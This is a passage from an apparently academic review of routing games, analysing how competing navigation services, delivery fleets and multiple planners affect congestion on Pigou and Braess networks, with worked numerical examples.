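For $K$ equal planners on Pigou's roads, the ratio of total cost to optimal cost is $4(K^2+K+1)/\big(3(K+1)^2\big)$, which rises from 1 towards 4/3 as $K$ grows. Roman and Turrini extend their worst-case formula to all networks by citing a theorem about individual drivers, but that theorem does not automatically cover planners with a sizeable share of the traffic. They also claim that planners jointly minimise Beckmann's potential. Their own example contradicts this, since the potential is lowest when everyone takes road 2. Their calculations for Pigou's roads do not depend on either claim. In simulations on a Braess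 network, one, two or three planners trained by reinforcement learning had total costs close to the formula's values.

### Competing services with users who may disobey

Wang and Anastasopoulos combine self-interested services with an obedience condition. Each service has a fixed population of users and chooses a probability distribution over ways of splitting them among the routes. The services draw their splits independently. Users know every service's policy but see only their own recommendation, and they ignore savings of up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$. If $z^k_r$ is the traffic that service $k$ sends along route $r$, and $z$ is the total traffic, its policy is obedient when

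$$E\big[z^k_r\,\big(c_r(z)-c_{r'}(z)-\varepsilon\big)\big]\le0\quad\text{for all routes } r \text{ and } r'.$$

In a fragmented obedient equilibrium, every service's policy meets this condition, and no service could reduce its own users' total travel time by changing to another policy that meets it, given what its rivals do.

Such an equilibrium is harder to guarantee than an ordinary one because a change in one service's policy changes which policies its rivals can use. Wang and Anastasopoulos prove that one exists under an assumption called lower hemicontinuity. It requires that, when rivals change their policies slightly, each of a service's obedient policies has a nearby policy that is obedient against the rivals' new policies. They do not derive this property from the latencies, so the existence result depends on assuming it.

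With affine latencies and up to four routes, each service can find its best policy by solving a semidefinite program over moments, as a single planner can. That policy depends on the service's rivals only through the average traffic they send along each route, because the draws are independent. To find an equilibrium, Wang and Anastasopoulos let the services take turns, each moving halfway towards its best policy. They have no proof that this process converges, so they check separately that the final policies are obedient and that no service can improve on its own.

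The model has no random state. When $\varepsilon=0$, adding the obedience inequalities over all services gives the obedience condition for a single planner who controls the combined traffic. Koessler and colleagues proved that, without uncertainty about the roads, such a planner can produce only Wardrop equilibria. So any improvement in traffic in this model comes from drivers' tolerance, whether there is one service or many.

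Their numerical example is a Braess network with one unit of traffic, fixed links that take 0.75 and a connecting road that takes no time. If $L$ is the traffic on each congestible link, the average trip takes $2L^2-1.5L+1.5$. This is lowest at $L=1/2$, when nobody uses the connecting road. Two limits can keep $L$ above that level:

- A driver on an outer route would save $0.75-L$ by switching to the connecting road, so obedience requires $L\ge0.75-\varepsilon$.
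- Each of $K$ equal services counts only its own users' delay, so it stops diverting them from the connecting road when $L$ has fallen to $0.75K/(K+1)$.

The higher limit determines the traffic. The results agree with the costs that Wang and Anastasopoulos computed for tolerances of 0.05 and 0.25.

| Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | One planner for everyone | Two services | Four services | Eight services |
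|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.500 | 1.500 | 1.500 | 1.500 |
| 0.05 | 1.430 | 1.430 | 1.430 | 1.430 |
| 0.10 | 1.370 | 1.370 | 1.370 | 1.389 |
| 0.25 or more | 1.250 | 1.250 | 1.320 | 1.389 |

At low tolerances, the number of services makes no difference because obedience is the tighter limit. Self-interest becomes the tighter limit above a tolerance of 0.15 with four services and about 0.08 with eight. Even drivers who obey any recommendation average 6% more than the optimum with four services and 11% more with eight.

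Two services reach the optimum only because of the numbers chosen for this example. If the fixed links took 0.8, two services would still send a fifteenth of drivers over the connecting road, even if every user followed their recommendations.

On this network, which has no uncertainty, four services do worse than one planner only if drivers ignore savings of more than a tenth of their trip. But in the running example, where the state is random, going from one service to four raises the average trip from 2.315 to 2.346 even when drivers act on every saving, however small ($\varepsilon=0$).

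### A fleet among drivers who choose for themselves

A delivery company can order its vehicles onto a route, so it has no obedience condition to meet. Ambrogio and colleagues (2026) study such a company on roads it shares with selfish drivers. The fleet's operator and the drivers receive different private messages about a random state, and the messages may be correlated.

In the Bayesian equilibrium, the operator responds to each possible message by choosing routes that minimise the fleet's expected total travel time, given the other traffic. The selfish drivers choose routes as in a Bayesian Wardrop equilibrium, given the fleet's policy.

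Ambrogio and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if latencies are convex and never fall with traffic. It is unique if latencies are also strictly increasing and satisfy

$$2\,\ell_e'>x_e\,\ell_e'',$$

where $x_e$ is the fleet's traffic on the link and the derivatives are taken at the total flow. Affine latencies that rise with traffic always meet this condition because their second derivative is zero. For latencies that rise with the fourth power of flow, it holds only if the fleet makes up less than two thirds of the link's traffic. The theorem requires it for every possible division of traffic, so it does not cover a link that the fleet might have to itself. There may still be only one equilibrium in that case.

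In their example, a fleet and a selfish population each make up one unit of traffic. Road 1 takes $4f_1$ on a quarter of days and $4f_1+1$ on the others, and road 2 always takes $8f_2$, where $f_i$ is the total traffic on road $i$. The fleet operator has no information about which kind of day it is. Each selfish driver gets one of two messages, and the first goes to half of them on the better days and two thirds on the worse ones. In equilibrium, the fleet sends two thirds of its vehicles down road 1, and 5/12 of the drivers with the first message and 11/12 of those with the second also take that road.

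Both roads then take 5.33 on the better days and 6 on the worse ones, the same as if everyone knew the state. Selfish drivers use both roads after either message, so the roads must be equally fast on average under the two different beliefs those messages produce. With only two states, the roads must then be equally fast in each state. The fleet has half the traffic but does not change the total flow on either road, because the selfish drivers offset whatever it does.

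A fleet may therefore need to be large before it changes traffic at all. *On the impact of coordinated fleets size on traffic efficiency* (Toso, Parise and colleagues, 2024) gives sufficient conditions under which a fleet has no effect until it reaches a minimum share of the traffic. Suppose road 1 always takes 1/2 and road 2 takes $f_2$. If a fleet with less than half of the traffic keeps off road 2, selfish drivers move onto it until it also takes 1/2. Only a larger fleet can reduce the average travel time, which falls to 0.453 when the fleet has three quarters of the traffic and to the optimum of 0.4375 when it has all of it.

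Toso and colleagues also cite earlier work in which fleets make traffic worse when there are several origins and destinations. For example, two units of traffic can use only road 2, where a trip takes $f_2$, while a third unit can also use road 1, where a trip takes $f_1+1$. If the drivers in the third unit choose for themselves, they all take road 1. Every trip then takes 2, and the total travel time is 6, the lowest possible. If a fleet operator controls the third unit, it moves a quarter of its vehicles to road 2 to relieve road 1. The fleet's average travel time falls to 1.875, but the other drivers' trips lengthen to 2.25 and the total rises to 6.375.

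### Services that compete for users

The fleets above have fixed sizes, but navigation companies also compete for users. *Strategic Information Platforms in Transportation Networks* (Tavafoghi, Shetty and colleagues, 2019) studies companies that earn money from advertising or subscriptions. In its model, drivers choose between a road whose condition is known and one whose condition is random.

A navigation company funded by advertising wants as many users as possible. Joining a service with an obedient policy never makes a driver worse off, so a company without rivals could attract everyone with any such policy. Tavafoghi and colleagues therefore assume that drivers may overlook small gains and that the company maximises how much better the average trip is for a user than for somebody who opts out.

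In the running example at $x=0.8$, such a company would produce nearly optimal traffic. The optimum puts an average of 0.45 units on road 1, which helps people without the app by making road 2 faster on average. The company prefers an average of 0.40, which leaves both roads equally slow for outsiders, but adjusts to the state exactly as a benevolent planner would. Its users average 2.32, compared with 2.315 at the optimum. Tavafoghi and colleagues prove that the two policies are the same when the difference between the roads' conditions is symmetric around zero.

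A subscription company without rivals produces the same traffic in this example. It earns as much by charging 40% of drivers a fee worth 0.20 units of travel time as by charging everyone 0.08. In both cases, the fee equals the whole benefit of subscribing. Tavafoghi and colleagues show that when drivers value their time differently and the same symmetry condition holds, the company earns most by setting a price that some drivers won't pay.

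With two or more companies, they prove that every company effectively reveals the state and that subscription fees fall to zero. In the running example, a company that keeps some drivers on the slower road offers an average trip of 2.32. A new rival could tell its users which road is faster, and its first users would average 2.20. As more drivers switch, this advantage shrinks until everyone averages 2.40, the same as with no navigation services.

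The published numerical example gives a total benefit of 1.75 under competition and 1.88 with one advertising company. But the paper's formula gives 1.875 under competition, which is no worse, so the example does not show a loss from competition.

Tavafoghi and colleagues suggest that competition explains why the main navigation apps are free and claim to show everyone the best route. Their theory fits that pattern, but it assumes that all companies have the same information and that entering the market is cheap. A company with better traffic data might be able to keep its users without revealing everything it knows. Tavafoghi and colleagues also rule out policies that depend on what rivals do, because the revelation principle can fail when companies use such policies.

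### When services can respond to each other

Competition was harmful in these models because services either took their rivals' policies as given or lost users by holding back. *When Competition Helps* (Geffner, Karpas and Tennenholtz, 2025) changes both assumptions. Each planner routes a fixed share of autonomous cars over Pigou's two roads every day and can react to what happened on previous days, though passengers can override the car's route.

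The planners begin with the optimal even split and rotate the cars between the roads, so that everyone averages 45 minutes. If too many cars take road 2, each planner responds by minimising its own users' travel time for a while, which raises the flow on road 2 to $K/(K+1)$ with $K$ equal planners. With four planners, road 2 then takes 48 minutes. A group of passengers who override their cars saves at most half an hour that day, but then loses at least three minutes a day compared with cooperation while the response lasts. A twelve-day response is enough to deter anyone sufficiently patient.

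The threat works only if selfish planning is bad enough. With two planners, road 2 would take 40 minutes during the punishment, so passengers could always take it and have a shorter trip than the average under cooperation. Geffner and colleagues prove that planners can sustain the optimum if each has less than a quarter of the traffic. Planners cannot sustain it if there are at most two of them or if one has more than half of the traffic. Geffner and colleagues conjecture that similar thresholds exist on other networks.

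This impossibility result depends on a rule against collective punishment, under which no planner may choose routes if another choice would have been better for every planner that day. Without the rule, even two planners could threaten to send all their cars down road 2. Geffner and colleagues consider such threats implausible because carrying them out would hurt the planners themselves. Competition is therefore necessary for the optimum only if one accepts that judgement.

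The scheme also deters only groups large enough to change the traffic. When traffic is modeled as a continuum, a single passenger who overrides the car goes unnoticed and saves half an hour each day the car would have taken road 1, so the cooperative split still violates the obedience condition. Geffner and colleagues describe a version in which planners can identify disobedient cars, which would also allow milder punishments.

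It is just as important that each planner's share of passengers is fixed. If passengers could change planners, a small newcomer could attract them by always using road 2. Its trips would take 30 minutes while the others cooperated. Even during a punishment by four equal planners, its trips would take 48 minutes, while everyone else's would average just over 50.
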